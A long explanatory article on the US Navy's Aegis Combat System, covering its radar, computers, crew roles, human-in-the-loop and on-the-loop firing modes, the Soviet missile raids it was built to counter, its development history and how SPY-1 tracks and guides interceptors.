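# The Aegis Combat System and Its Automatic Engagement Modes

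## What Aegis is and who operates it

The Aegis Combat System combines radar, computers and weapons to defend the ship that carries it and nearby ships against aircraft and missiles. US Navy cruisers and destroyers use it, as do ships of five allied navies. The American electronics company RCA developed it, and Lockheed Martin builds it today. The Navy named the system in 1969 after the shield of Zeus in Greek myth. The first Aegis ship, the cruiser USS Ticonderoga, entered service in 1983.

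Aegis's designers worried that Soviet anti-ship missiles would arrive in large numbers, and they wanted a ship that could react faster than people passing messages to one another. So they gave the computer work that sailors had done on earlier ships. The crew decides how much of that work it does. They can set Aegis so that no missile launches without a human order, or so that it fires at anything matching a rule they have written unless somebody stops it.

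### The parts of the system

The U.S. Navy's official fact file, *AEGIS Weapon System*, describes Aegis as a single system running "from detection to kill". The system starts with its radar, which on most ships is the SPY-1. The radar uses flat panels fixed to the ship's superstructure instead of a rotating dish. The panels steer their beams electronically, which lets one radar search the sky, follow more than 100 objects and help guide missiles in flight at the same time. The newest destroyers have a more sensitive radar, the SPY-6.

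The radar sends its data to a group of computers. The most important for this subject is Command and Decision (C&D), which evaluates what the radar has found, applies the crew's rules and orders engagements. The missiles are stored in the Mark 41 Vertical Launching System, a block of cells set into the deck. The main air defense missiles are the Standard Missile family and the smaller, shorter-ranged Evolved SeaSparrow. Some of these need a separate radar, called an illuminator, to light up the target in the last seconds of flight.

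Two more systems defend the ship at close range. Phalanx is a 20-millimeter gun with its own radar, effective to about a mile. Nulka is a small hovering rocket that acts as a decoy by giving incoming missiles a more attractive radar target than the ship. Destroyers also have a 5-inch gun. The launcher can hold Tomahawk cruise missiles for attacking land targets, and the wider combat system also covers submarines and surface ships, but air and missile defense is where the automatic modes matter.

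### Ships and navies

The U.S. Navy's *Destroyers (DDG 51)*, updated in July 2026, lists 74 Arleigh Burke-class destroyers received by the service, but official lists run behind events, and this one omits two ships. Harvey C. Barnum Jr. entered service in April (Navy Leaders, *US Navy Commissions New Arleigh Burke-Class Destroyer*, 2026) and Ted Stevens in October (Naval News, *U.S. Navy Commissions Flight III Destroyer USS Ted Stevens (DDG 128)*, 2026), bringing the total to 76.

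The cruiser fleet, by contrast, is shrinking. The Navy bought 27 Ticonderoga-class cruisers, according to the Congressional Research Service. It retired the first five in 2004 and 2005 because modernizing them would have cost too much, and it began retiring the rest in fiscal year 2022. Two more, Lake Erie and Shiloh, had their farewell ceremonies in September 2026, according to Naval Today's *US Navy decommissions two Ticonderoga-class cruisers* (2026). Five remain. The Navy has no replacement cruiser planned, and it decided to keep three of the old ones in service past their expected service life, to as late as 2029, according to its announcement *SECNAV Announces Service Life Extensions for 3 Cruisers* (2024).

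Allied governments began buying Aegis in the late 1980s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Aegis Ballistic Missile Defense (BMD) Program*. The position in late 2026 is roughly this:

| Navy | In service | Number | Building or planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Arleigh Burke destroyers, Ticonderoga cruisers | 81 | 23 destroyers |
| Japan | Kongō, Atago and Maya destroyers | 8 | 2 large missile-defense ships |
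| Spain | Álvaro de Bazán frigates | 5 | 5 frigates |
| South Korea | Sejong the Great destroyers | 4 | 2 destroyers |
| Norway | Fridtjof Nansen frigates | 4 | none |
| Australia | Hobart destroyers | 3 | 6 frigates |

That makes about 105 ships, more than three quarters of them American. The shipbuilder launched South Korea's sixth Aegis destroyer around the start of October, according to Naval News' *HD HHI Launches Third KDX-III Batch-II Destroyer for ROK Navy* (2026), but the ship is not yet in service. Norway bought five frigates and lost one after a collision with a tanker. Canada plans 15 Aegis ships and Germany five. Land installations in Romania and Poland use the same radar and computers against ballistic missiles. Three modern American destroyers, those of the Zumwalt class, use a combat system other than Aegis.

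### The combat information center

A new Arleigh Burke destroyer has a crew of 359. Those who fight an air battle sit in one compartment, the combat information center (CIC), at consoles that show what the sensors have found. *At RIMPAC, Korea's newest warships signal Navy's growing role* (Bahk, 2026) describes a drill in the CIC of the South Korean destroyer Jeongjo the Great in which all conversation stopped when someone announced a possible missile launch.

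The captain is responsible for every weapon the ship fires. No captain can stay in the CIC around the clock, so a tactical action officer (TAO) is always on watch there to fight the ship on the captain's behalf. The captain decides how much authority the TAO has, and may let the TAO fire in self-defense without asking first or insist on giving the order personally whenever there is time.

The best public account of the rest of the team is *Multi-Agent Simulation of Human Behavior in Naval Air Defense* (Calfee and Rowe, 2004), by a Navy lieutenant and a computer scientist at the Naval Postgraduate School. It describes the eleven air-defense positions on an Aegis cruiser that also coordinates the defense of a whole carrier group. Some jobs therefore exist twice, once for the ship and once for the group.

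Several of the eleven gather information. The radar systems controller runs the SPY-1. The electronic warfare officer monitors radar emissions from aircraft and missiles, which often reveal their type. The identification supervisor sends electronic challenges to unknown aircraft and, on orders, has them questioned or warned by radio. Another operator manages the data links through which ships and aircraft share what they have detected, and another keeps watch over friendly aircraft. Above them, the anti-air warfare coordinator works with the TAO, managing the identification of contacts and advising on or directing the response. The missile systems supervisor fires the ship's missiles and the Phalanx gun when ordered. The last position belongs to a technician who keeps the equipment running.

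Calfee and Rowe simulated this team on a computer, using interviews with five experienced air-defense specialists. When they changed the TAO from fully rested to exhausted, the officer's error rate changed by 67 percent on average, while the time per task changed by only 4 percent. This is weak evidence about real crews because the program had the specialists' views on fatigue built into it. It is still a fair record of what the specialists expected, which was that a tired officer would work at nearly the usual speed but make many more mistakes.

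### Tracks, identification and permission to fire

When the radar detects a new object, Aegis opens a record called a track and assigns it a number. Later echoes update the object's position, course, speed and altitude. The track also holds an identity, which starts as "unknown" and changes as evidence comes in. People in the CIC usually see the object only as a symbol on a screen, and they refer to it by its track number.

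This is efficient, but the track number is easy to get wrong under pressure, and people can then be talking about the wrong aircraft even when the radar is working perfectly. Calfee and Rowe summarize research into the causes of the 1988 shootdown of an Iranian airliner by the cruiser USS Vincennes. The problems it identified included people forgetting or confusing track numbers, mixing up the figures for a contact's movement, and sticking to a first judgment of the threat after new information arrived.

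In identification friend or foe (IFF), the ship transmits a coded radio signal, and a transponder on the aircraft automatically sends a coded reply. The signals come in several types, called modes. Civil airliners and military aircraft share one mode, while the encrypted military modes are for friendly forces only. A correct encrypted reply is therefore strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly. A missing reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because the transponder may be broken, switched off or loaded with the wrong code.

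So the team has to weigh IFF together with where the contact came from, whether it is closing, how high and fast it is flying and what it is transmitting. Calfee and Rowe modeled this as a score, with thresholds based on the specialists' advice and the practice of operating forces. A score of 470 meant "neutral" at the lowest alert level, "suspect" at the middle level and "hostile" at the highest, so the label on the screen depends partly on how much danger the crew already believes it is in.

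Permission to fire comes from the rules of engagement, the orders in which higher authorities tell commanders when and against whom they may use force. A hostile label alone does not give that permission. American rules preserve a commander's right to defend the ship against an attack, or when there is a clear sign that one is imminent. The crew also enters rules into Aegis, called doctrine statements, which the computer follows. The captain must make sure that these never permit anything the rules of engagement forbid.

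### The stages of an engagement

An engagement starts when the radar detects an object and holds it long enough to form a track. The next step is to identify the track. If it is hostile and the rules allow an attack, the crew or the computer assigns a weapon by choosing a missile, checking that it can reach the target and scheduling an illuminator if the missile needs one. After the order to fire, the crew or the computer assesses whether the target has disappeared or is still coming.

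The last stage matters a great deal because the first missiles may miss. In Calfee and Rowe's simulation, each missile has a 70 percent chance of hitting, and the ship fires two at a target, then two more if both miss. These values are simplified to avoid using classified data. If each shot is independent, the first pair has a 91 percent chance of at least one hit, and both pairs together have a chance of more than 99 percent. But the second pair helps only if there is time to notice the miss and fire again.

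### The radar horizon and the time available

How much time there is depends first of all on the curve of the Earth. A radar cannot detect a low-flying missile that is still below the horizon, however powerful the radar may be. The distance at which the missile comes into view is approximately

d = 4.12 (√h₁ + √h₂)

where d is in kilometers, h₁ is the height of the radar in meters and h₂ is the height of the missile in meters. The formula comes from simple geometry. From a height h above a sphere of radius R, the horizon lies at a distance of about √(2Rh). Normal air bends radio waves slightly downward, so they reach a little beyond the visible horizon, and engineers allow for this by pretending that the Earth's radius is a third larger than it is. Putting in that radius and converting the units gives the 4.12. The two square roots are there because the radar and the missile each have their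 own distance to the horizon.

For a radar 15 meters above the water, a missile flying at 5 meters comes over the horizon about 25 kilometers away. At 300 meters per second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile reaches the ship in about 84 seconds. At three times that speed, it takes 28 seconds. Doubling the radar's height adds only about 22 seconds of warning against the slower missile. An aircraft at 3,000 meters comes over the horizon about 240 kilometers away, which is why flying low is so valuable to an attacker.

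The crew can use only part of the 84 seconds. Suppose the captain wants to hit the missile at least 8 kilometers away, and the interceptor averages 800 meters per second. The incoming missile passes the 8-kilometer mark 57 seconds after it appears, and the interceptor needs 10 seconds to get there. That leaves 47 seconds to detect and identify the missile, choose a weapon and give the order to fire, with no time for a second attempt. Calfee and Rowe's specialists thought that an officer of balanced temperament might take up to 20 seconds to make a decision, and a cautious one up to 30. Two balanced officers deciding in turn could use up 40 of the 47 seconds.

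### In the loop and on the loop

Writers on automated weapons distinguish between a person "in the loop" in this sequence, who must approve each shot before the ship fires, and a person "on the loop", who supervises a system that fires without approval unless that person stops it.

Aegis can operate with a person in the loop or on the loop. In its Auto-Special setting, for instance, the crew is on the loop. A slow decision may let an attacking missile through when a person is in the loop, or kill the people in a wrongly targeted aircraft when a person is on the loop. Calfee and Rowe wrote that modern anti-ship missiles can be too fast for a human team to communicate and react, but that fully automating air defense would be dangerous because conditions vary too widely to do without human judgment.

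The person who has to approve a shot and the person who can only stop it both usually judge the target from its track on the display. If the identity shown there is wrong, it may mislead one as easily as the other.

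## The Soviet missile raids Aegis was designed to defeat

The Soviet Navy had no carrier fleet to match the American one. From 1954 its staff knew that American carriers held nuclear weapons and aircraft that could drop them on Soviet bases, and it wanted to hit the carriers before those aircraft took off. It planned to launch large numbers of guided missiles at them from far away. A crew that had 84 seconds to stop one low-flying missile might have had to stop dozens in about the same time.

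*Kamikazes* (Tokarev, 2014) describes the plan in detail. Tokarev, a former Soviet naval officer who joined in 1988 as a communications officer, drew partly on correspondence with a retired bomber general. His figures are therefore better evidence of what the planners intended than of what the crews could have done.

### The planned attack on a carrier

By the early 1980s the Soviets planned to send a whole air division of about 100 bombers against each carrier, with 70 to 80 of them carrying missiles. NATO called the two types of bomber Badger and Backfire. The Badger was slow and fairly easy for fighters to shoot down. The Backfire could fly at almost twice the speed of sound, and Air Power Australia gives it a reach of 2,200 nautical miles without refueling. It could carry three missiles, but experienced crews insisted on one because the extra missiles slowed the aircraft too much.

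The bombers would fly out in radio silence and split up about 500 kilometers from the carrier group. Two reconnaissance Badgers would go ahead at less than 200 meters, to stay under the American radar, and look for the carrier. They had to find it by eye because the Americans sometimes put a large tanker in the middle of the formation, made it look like a carrier on radar, and sent the real carrier off alone. Nobody expected the Badgers to come back after they had radioed the carrier's position. Meanwhile, a squadron of Backfires would fly high and launch a few missiles from long range to draw the defenders' attention.

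Then the main force would attack. One group of aircraft would distract the defenders, another would jam their radars and fire missiles that home on radar signals, and two or three strike groups would approach from different directions and altitudes. The bombers would also release chaff, strips of metal foil that produce false radar echoes. All the strike groups had to launch within one minute, or two at most. In exercises, the staff counted the attack as a failure if the launches took longer. They calculated that sinking a carrier could take up to 12 hits with ordinary warheads or one with a nuclear warhead, and they expected to lose half the aircraft.

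Submarines and surface ships would attack as well. Up to 15 nuclear submarines would put to sea, including two missile submarines for each target carrier. In peacetime, a Soviet destroyer or frigate often followed a carrier within sight, which was the most reliable way to locate it. If war broke out, the captain was to radio the carrier's position and then shell its flight deck until his ship was sunk.

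The bombers' main missile was the Kh-22, which was more than 11 meters long and carried over a ton of explosive. It flew at three times the speed of sound for up to 400 kilometers. According to Tokarev, the submarines' missiles had similar speeds and warheads but flew low over the sea. Phillips (1981) calculated in *Battle Group Operations* that a missile as fast as the Kh-22 covers 100 nautical miles in about three minutes. In that time the defenders must complete every stage of an engagement, including deciding which ship should fire, for each missile in the raid.

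The Soviets might not have managed such good timing. Bomber crews hardly trained with ships and submarines, and their radio links often failed because somebody had the wrong frequency or call sign. The submarines had to wait near the surface with their antennas up for two hours before launching, and the services had no joint manual for the combined attack until 1993. But the bombers were a serious threat even on their own. In 1982, eight Backfires flew mock missile attacks against the carriers Enterprise and Midway in the North Pacific, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US says Soviet bombers ran mock attack on fleet* (1982).

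### The sinking of the Eilat

On October 21, 1967, two small Egyptian boats fired four Soviet-made Styx missiles and sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat off Port Said. Kojukharov (2005), a Bulgarian naval officer, writes that the Eilat's captain was worried only about submarines and ignored the two boats on his radar because they looked like small craft he had sunk near the same place in June. Lockheed Martin's *AEGIS, Shield of the Fleet* puts the dead at 47, and SOFREP's *This Deadly Gun Is the Navy's Last Line of Defense* at 49. The Styx was a simple missile that flew at about nine tenths of the speed of sound and had a range of up to 54 nautical miles, depending on the version.

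No anti-ship cruise missile had sunk a warship before. Brock University's *Brock's Armstrong comments on significance of naval turning point anniversary* quotes Michael Armstrong, who studies missile combat mathematically, as saying that the attack "opened the eyes of navies around the world." According to the history site Naval Gazing, the Israeli navy gave up large ships and bought missile boats, which did well in the 1973 war, largely because of electronic warfare. Other navies kept their large ships and gave them better defenses. NavWeaps reports that one of the US Navy's first steps was a program to improve ships' detection of radio emissions from incoming missiles and to connect the detection equipment to their other sensors.

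The sinking of the Eilat probably made it easier to justify a program that already existed. The Navy had asked for the system in 1963 and settled its basic design in 1965. Lockheed Martin, which now builds Aegis, nonetheless presents the sinking as the moment when the Navy decided it needed a new system.

### Why the older missile ships would have failed

American warships of the 1960s carried the Terrier, Tartar and Talos families of air defense missiles. A rotating radar searched the sky. The crew decided which contacts were dangerous and assigned each one to a separate radar, called an illuminator, which had to turn to face its target. *The Politics of Developing the Aegis Combat System, Pt. 1* explains that the usual practice was one illuminator per target. The illuminator was busy until the missile finished its flight.

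All of this was slow. If the search radar turns once every 10 seconds, a missile at three times the speed of sound moves about 9 kilometers between looks, and the crew needs several looks to work out its course. On ships without a computer to plot the positions, sailors then marked them by hand on a plotting board and told one another what they saw. Adelaide Madsen, who worked on the Aegis program, said that even the most advanced Tartar was still basically a manual system (Hayes and Smith 1994, *The Politics of Naval Innovation*). The Navy hoped to cut Tartar's reaction time to about 45 seconds, which she thought was unrealistic.

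The illuminators would have been a problem even for a very fast crew, as an invented raid shows. Suppose that twelve missiles arrive within 120 seconds and the ship can engage them only during that time. It has two illuminators, and each shot occupies one of them for 40 seconds. The number of shots is

2 × (120 ÷ 40) = 6

Six missiles get through even if every shot hits. If each shot has a 70 percent chance of hitting, as in Calfee and Rowe's simulation, the ship stops about four missiles and eight get through. Carrying more interceptors would not change either result.

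Two more illuminators would give the ship twelve shots, one for each missile. But then every shot has to hit, and the chance of that is 0.7¹², or about 1.4 percent. Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey (2001), in *Integrated Ship Defense*, give the general formula. If each shot has a probability p of stopping a missile, and the ship fires m shots at each of n missiles, the chance that none gets through is

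P = (1 − (1 − p)ᵐ)ⁿ

If twelve missiles attack and each shot has a 70 percent chance of stopping its target, two shots at each missile give a 32 percent chance of stopping them all. Three shots give 72 percent and four give 91 percent. Four shots at each missile add up to 48, which two illuminators can support in 120 seconds only if each shot needs an illuminator for no more than 5 seconds. Aegis's ability to steer its missiles without an illuminator for most of their flight therefore matters a great deal. The formula also overstates the defenders' chances because it treats every shot as independent, when jamming that spoils the first shot may well spoil the second.

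The Soviets planned raids of 70 or more missiles in a minute, so a raid of twelve would have been small, but a carrier would have had several ships defending it.

### Shooting the bombers first

The main alternative was for fighters to shoot down the bombers before they launched their missiles. The first version of the Kh-22 made this easier, because its own radar had to find the target while the missile was still attached to the bomber. Until then, the Navy's F-14 fighters could attack the Backfire bomber with their long-range Phoenix missiles.

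*The Kamikaze Throughline* (Pitrof, 2025) traces the idea of fighting as far out as possible to the Navy's early failures against Japanese suicide aircraft in the Second World War. By 1981, according to Phillips, fighters covered the zone from 100 to 300 nautical miles out. Ships' missiles covered the area inside that, and guns, decoys and other short-range defenses protected each ship within about 5 miles. Tokarev thinks the fighters mattered most and that the Navy should have chosen the F-111B, a heavier fighter it rejected, over the F-14. An F-14 could take off with six Phoenix missiles but was too heavy to land with all of them, so its crew might have had to drop two in the sea.

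Fighters could not defend the fleet alone, however. They had to be in the air and in the right place, and they depended on controllers to direct them. Soviet planners meant to fool these controllers by overloading their radars or by making a real attack look like a decoy the controllers had seen before. They also considered sending long-range fighters to shoot down the American radar aircraft. Fighters also could not stop a submarine before it launched its missiles. Even the Navy's aviation bureau, which was developing the fighter defense, knew that ships' missiles would have to back it up, according to Hayes and Smith.

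Another option was to rely more on jamming and decoys. This was reasonable, since Soviet planners, according to Tokarev, had no great faith in their missiles' ability to resist jamming. But a captain cannot be sure in advance that jamming and decoys will deceive the missile.

### Typhon, the first attempt

The Navy had started work on a better missile ship ten years before the Eilat sank. In 1957 the Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) at Johns Hopkins University studied the air attacks the fleet could expect by 1970. The result was a system called Typhon. Gussow and Prettyman (1992), who worked on it, recount its history in *Typhon*.

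Typhon was to have two missiles, one with a range of 200 nautical miles and the other 40. The ship had to have the smaller one ready within 10 seconds and launch one every 10 seconds, or about twelve in the two-minute raid above. A single radar with electronically steered beams would search the sky, follow several hundred targets and send commands to the missiles.

The technology of the time was not good enough. Transistors and printed circuit boards were still new, and computers had difficulty processing radar data in real time. APL's small experimental radar tracked two helicopters at once in 1962, but the full system was enormous, expensive and unreliable. The Navy canceled the planned Typhon cruiser in 1962 and used the money to repair its existing missile systems. The whole program was canceled in November 1963. The Navy still put the radar on a test ship, USS Norton Sound, where it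 broke down often and could not detect targets far enough away.

The basic idea of Typhon survived, and so did much of what the engineers had learned. Rear Admiral Wayne Meyer, who later ran the Aegis program, often said, "Without Typhon, there would be no Aegis."

### The Advanced Surface Missile System and its five requirements

In 1963 the Navy started again with the Advanced Surface Missile System. *AEGIS* (Flanagan and Sweet, 1981) describes how seven teams of companies proposed designs and a group led by Frederic Withington, a retired admiral, combined the best parts. By 1965 the group had settled on a design very close to the one that went to sea in the 1980s. The program then lost time while the Army and Navy investigated whether it could share a system with what became the Army's Patriot. They decided that the two programs could not share the whole system. In December 1969 the Navy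 gave RCA the contract and the system got its new name, Aegis, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Index to the Oral History of Rear Admiral Wayne E. Meyer*.

Also in 1969, the Defense Department set minimum standards for Aegis. If Aegis missed one, the department would review the program and might cancel it. Flanagan and Sweet list five main requirements, based partly on what had gone wrong with the older missiles.

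Aegis needed **fast reaction** to counter fast, low-flying missiles. The radar had to detect and track targets automatically, and computers had to be able to handle most of an engagement. Prengaman and colleagues, writing about a later system for other ships, gave the example of a missile that appears 10 miles away, flying at half a nautical mile per second. It arrives in 20 seconds, and a manual decision typically takes 15. They also acknowledged that the computer might fire at the wrong thing.

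**High firepower** was meant to let the ship survive a saturation raid. The ship needed many missiles in the air at once, so it could not dedicate an illuminator to each missile for its whole flight.

**Resistance to jamming and clutter** meant the radar had to keep working despite jammers, chaff, rain and echoes from the sea. In the late 1960s, APL built an experimental radar to test ways of doing this. It could change frequency and mark its pulses with a code, which helps separate real echoes from other signals.

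**High availability** meant that the system had to work whenever the crew needed it, because a raid might come without warning. Aegis therefore includes equipment that tests the rest of the system for faults. Congress later also required that sailors be able to maintain Aegis at sea without help from the manufacturer's engineers.

**Area coverage** meant defending the whole group of ships. A ship that could protect only itself would be of little use to a carrier several miles away, so Aegis needed long-range missiles and a radar that covered every direction.

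### The fight over cost

Meyer, then a captain, took over the project in 1970 and soon had to defend it. Hone and colleagues recount that a senior Navy development official wanted to stop work on the radar because it would cost more than it was worth. Its supporters replied that the project team had already made the radar much lighter and cheaper and expected to do so again.

Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, the head of the Navy, needed to replace a large number of Second World War destroyers, and every expensive ship left less money for the others. In December 1971 he asked for a smaller, cheaper Aegis. Meyer's office had already considered and rejected this because, according to Madsen in Hayes and Smith, automation, rapid reaction and the ability to handle many targets cost about the same however the engineers packaged them. Zumwalt thought about canceling the program. But in July 1972 the Navy flew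 its own new anti-ship missile, Harpoon, which showed how good such weapons were becoming, and he had no other medium-range system that could shoot them down. He approved Aegis production that November.

In 1973 RCA used the radar to track aircraft from a test site in New Jersey. Sailors ran the system for two days in November, and then workers took it apart and flew it to California to install it on Norton Sound, the ship that had carried Typhon's radar. *AEGIS* (Flanagan and Luke, 1981) reports that on May 16, 1974, the system automatically detected, tracked and engaged two target drones, intercepting both and physically hitting the second.

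The program was nearly canceled because Congress and the Defense Department disagreed about which ship should carry Aegis. Congress passed a law in 1974 that favored nuclear power for major warships. The Defense Department objected that nuclear ships would cost too much to buy in useful numbers, and in January 1975 it decided to request no money for Aegis ships in the next budget. A Senate subcommittee then cut the ships' development money, and Meyer warned that his offices would have to close. In September 1975 Congress accepted a conventionally powered ship after President Gerald Ford promised to explain in writing why the Navy needed one. The Navy used the hull design of its Spruance-class destroyers, which it already knew how to build.

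In 1976 the Navy gave Meyer control of the ships as well as the combat system. By then he wanted Aegis to coordinate the defense of a whole carrier group. One former deputy thought there would have been no Aegis ship without Meyer. *AEGIS* (Hudson, 2022) gives more credit to the Navy's internal competition and culture.

Complaints about money continued until the first ship was ready. Investigators for the House Appropriations Committee found large reserve funds in Meyer's program, and Congress cut $524 million from the program's 1983 budget. A committee staff member told Hayes and Smith that the cut had caused no difficulty, which he took as proof that the program had been given too much money. Meyer's former managers admitted some excess but said they had needed reserves because so much of the technology was new. The Navy commissioned USS Ticonderoga in January 1983, about twenty years after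 it had first asked for the system.

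## How Aegis detects, tracks and shoots down a missile

The slower missile from the earlier example comes over the horizon about 25 kilometers away and hits the ship 84 seconds later if nothing stops it. Most Aegis crews today would counter it with the same basic equipment that Ticonderoga carried to sea in 1983: a SPY-1 radar, a chain of computers, a missile launcher and several illuminators.

### Steering a beam without turning the antenna

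Each of SPY-1's flat panels is an octagon about 3.7 meters across, with more than 4,000 small radiating elements that all transmit the same radio wave. When the elements transmit in step, the waves add up straight ahead of the panel and mostly cancel in other directions, which makes a narrow beam. To steer the beam, the radar shifts the timing slightly from one element to the next, so that the waves add up at an angle instead.

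Engineers measure this shift as a fraction of a wave cycle and call it a phase shift. To send the beam at an angle θ away from straight ahead, neighboring elements must differ by

Δφ = 2πd sin θ / λ

where d is the distance between the elements and λ is the wavelength. The reason is that a distant target off to one side is farther from one element than from its neighbor, by d sin θ. The wave from the farther element needs a head start that makes up this distance.

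SPY-1 works in the S band, according to CSIS's *AN/SPY-1 Radar*, and its wavelength is between 7.5 and 10 centimeters. If the wavelength is 10 centimeters, the elements are 5 centimeters apart and the target is 30 degrees to one side, the extra distance is 5 × sin 30° = 2.5 centimeters, or a quarter of a wavelength. The formula gives π/2, or 90 degrees, so each element is a quarter of a cycle out of step with the one before it, and the fifth is back in step with the first. The computer moves the beam just by changing these settings, which takes microseconds. The panel receives in the same way, by shifting the signals from its elements so that echoes from the chosen direction add up.

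The early phase shifters had only 16 settings, so the computer had to round each shift to the nearest multiple of 22.5 degrees. Small errors like these send some energy in the wrong directions and let a jammer's signal in from the side. The phase shifters in an improved radar, the SPY-1B, had 128 settings. Irzinski explains in *APL Contributions to AEGIS* that the new panels also had to be made very precisely to reduce this leakage, which was essential for resisting jamming.

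A beam gets wider as the radar steers it away from straight ahead. At 45 degrees it is about 1.4 times as wide as at the center, and it widens quickly beyond that. This is why the ship has four panels, each covering a quarter of the horizon.

Public sources give SPY-1's peak power, meaning its power during a pulse, as either 4 or 6 megawatts. The lower figure fits the published details of the first production version, which had 32 amplifier tubes of 132 kilowatts each, or about 4.2 megawatts in total. The average power is much lower because the radar transmits only about 1 percent of the time. One published figure for it is 58 kilowatts.

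### Sharing time between searching and tracking

Flanagan and Luke explain that the original SPY-1A transmits only one pulsed beam at any instant, sending it from the four panels in a planned sequence. The first design had a separate transmitter for each panel. APL worked out that two panels could share one if a switch could redirect very high power within microseconds. Nobody sold such a switch, so several contractors designed one and APL tested the results. According to Irzinski, sharing the transmitters cut the cost considerably without reducing the radar's performance.

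Because the radar has only one beam, its main constraint is time. As a rough estimate, a panel 3.7 meters across makes a beam about 1.5 degrees wide at a wavelength of 10 centimeters. Covering the full horizon takes about 240 beam positions, and covering the whole sky takes about 9,000. A pulse takes 0.17 milliseconds to reach an object 25 kilometers away and return, and 2 milliseconds for an object 300 kilometers away. Sending one pulse in each direction therefore takes about 0.04 seconds for the horizon out to 25 kilometers and 18 seconds for the whole sky out to 300 kilometers. The real times are longer because the radar often needs several pulses in the same direction.

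It makes sense to search the horizon more often than the high sky, because low missiles appear with little warning. Tracking also takes time. If the radar spends 2 milliseconds of every second on each of 100 distant tracks, that takes a fifth of its time. Missiles in flight need beams as well. A scheduling program gives each job a priority and chooses the next beam accordingly. SPY-1 can return to an important object at once and leave an unimportant one for later, whereas a rotating radar has to wait for its antenna to come around again.

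### How an echo becomes a track

When one of the horizon beams hits the missile, a faint echo comes back, and the radar compares it with a threshold. If the threshold is too low, waves, birds and electrical noise will produce false detections, but if it is too high, the radar will detect the missile late. The radar also compares the echoes of successive pulses. A fast missile's echo changes from one pulse to the next much more than that of a hillside or a slow wave, which lets the signal processor filter out much of the background.

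One echo is still poor evidence, so a radar of this kind immediately sends another beam to the same place. If that beam also returns an echo, the radar takes further measurements to determine how the object is moving, and the computer opens a track. No one in the CIC has to notice the echo on a screen first. Flanagan and Luke wrote in 1981 that the radar could support an engagement from detection to interception "without operator intervention."

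The radar worked less well near land. On Ticonderoga's first deployment, off the coast of Lebanon, it picked up swarms of insects and echoes from the mountains. Engineers had to rewrite about 10 percent of the radar's software, some 30,000 lines. The new version let operators change the radar's sensitivity in different areas and mark the directions from which they expected a threat. *The shield of the fleet* (Watermolen, 2025), an article for the Navy laboratory that tests Aegis, mentions only the deployment's successes, such as helping to direct thousands of aircraft interceptions. Both accounts can be true, because the radar may have followed aircraft well and still produced many false tracks.

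FAS's *AN/SPY-1 Radar* says that crews who set the radar to search above the terrain, to avoid false targets, may make the ship more vulnerable to low, fast missiles. The crew's choice of settings, made hours before anyone has to decide whether to fire, can therefore affect whether the computer gets a track at all. A later version, the SPY-1D(V), has a new processor for starting tracks near coasts.

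### From the track to the launch

SPY-1 passes the track to Command and Decision (C&D), which combines it with information from other sensors. C&D's operators can send an IFF challenge and compare the track with what the electronic warfare equipment has detected. According to *AN/SPY-1 Radar System*, part of a Navy training manual, they also manage data links, alerts and "weapon tight" zones, where the ship may fire only at targets that the crew has identified as hostile. C&D then applies the crew's doctrine statements, which, together with the mode, determine whether a person or the computer orders the engagement.

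The order goes to the weapons control system, which works out whether an interceptor can reach the missile, where the two will meet and when to launch. It also reserves an illuminator for the last seconds before intercept. The Mk 99 fire control system points the illuminator, a dish antenna called the SPG-62. A Ticonderoga cruiser has four of these, an Arleigh Burke destroyer three, and the Spanish, Norwegian and Australian ships two each.

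| From | To | What passes between them |
|---|---|---|
| SPY-1 | C&D | The track's position, course, speed and altitude |
| C&D | Weapons control system | The order to engage a particular track |
| Weapons control system | Launcher | Which interceptor to fire and when, with its first instructions |
| Weapons control system | SPY-1 | Steering commands for the interceptor in flight |
| SPY-1 | Interceptor | The same commands, by radio |
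| Weapons control system and SPY-1 | Mk 99 | Which target to illuminate, and where it is |
| Mk 99 | SPG-62 | Where to point and when to transmit |

C&D follows the crew's orders and rules to decide whether the ship engages, and the weapons control system works out how. If C&D has the wrong identity for an aircraft, the weapons control system will still correctly calculate how to intercept it. The division is not complete, though. *Fire Control Systems*, also from the Navy's training material, notes that crews use doctrine statements to control programs in SPY-1 and the weapons control system as well as in C&D.

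The ship normally needs its own SPY-1 track to fire. Ticonderoga cruisers have a second air search radar, mounted higher up, but according to FAS they cannot engage a target using that radar's track alone. The exception is a ship with the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), which shares radar data between ships and aircraft.

The first five Aegis cruisers had two-rail launchers, which machinery reloaded from a magazine below deck. The U.S. Navy fitted the sixth, USS Bunker Hill, with the vertical launching system instead. Each missile is stored in its own canister and launches directly from it, so the crew does not have to wait for a reload or turn the launcher toward the target.

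### Radio commands first, illumination at the end

After the ship launches an interceptor, SPY-1 tracks both the interceptor and the incoming missile. The weapons control system keeps recalculating where they will meet, and SPY-1 sends the interceptor corrections by radio. During this phase, called midcourse guidance, the SM-2 does not need to detect the target, so the ship can use its illuminators for other shots.

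When engineers tested the missile's receiver with the radar, they doubted how well it would cope with jamming and distorted signals. APL bought a receiver, tested it with its experimental radar and found that it was too sensitive to both. APL then designed a better way of processing the signal, which went into the production missiles, according to Irzinski.

Radio commands alone are not accurate enough to hit a small missile. A beam 1.5 degrees wide is about 650 meters across at a distance of 25 kilometers. The radar can estimate where the target is within the beam, but the same error in angle causes a larger miss at a longer distance. The interceptor's own measurements get more accurate as it approaches the target, so the Mk 99 points an SPG-62 at the incoming missile and the interceptor homes in on the reflection. This is called semi-active homing because the interceptor carries the receiver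 but the transmitter stays on the ship.

*Advanced Radar Technology*, a report written after an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with missiles in 1987, puts the interceptor's switch from commands to homing at 3 to 4 nautical miles (5.6 to 7.4 kilometers) from the target. If the interceptor flies at 800 meters per second and the incoming missile at 300, they close at 1,100 meters per second and meet 5 to 7 seconds later. Against a missile flying at 900 meters per second, this would take only 3 to 4 seconds. The illuminator's dish also has to turn mechanically toward the target beforehand, so eight seconds is a reasonable allowance for each shot.

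According to FAS, once the first salvo is launched, the weapons control system blocks a second one against the same target until the first has been evaluated, either by a person or automatically. This saves interceptors but delays the next shot if the first salvo misses.

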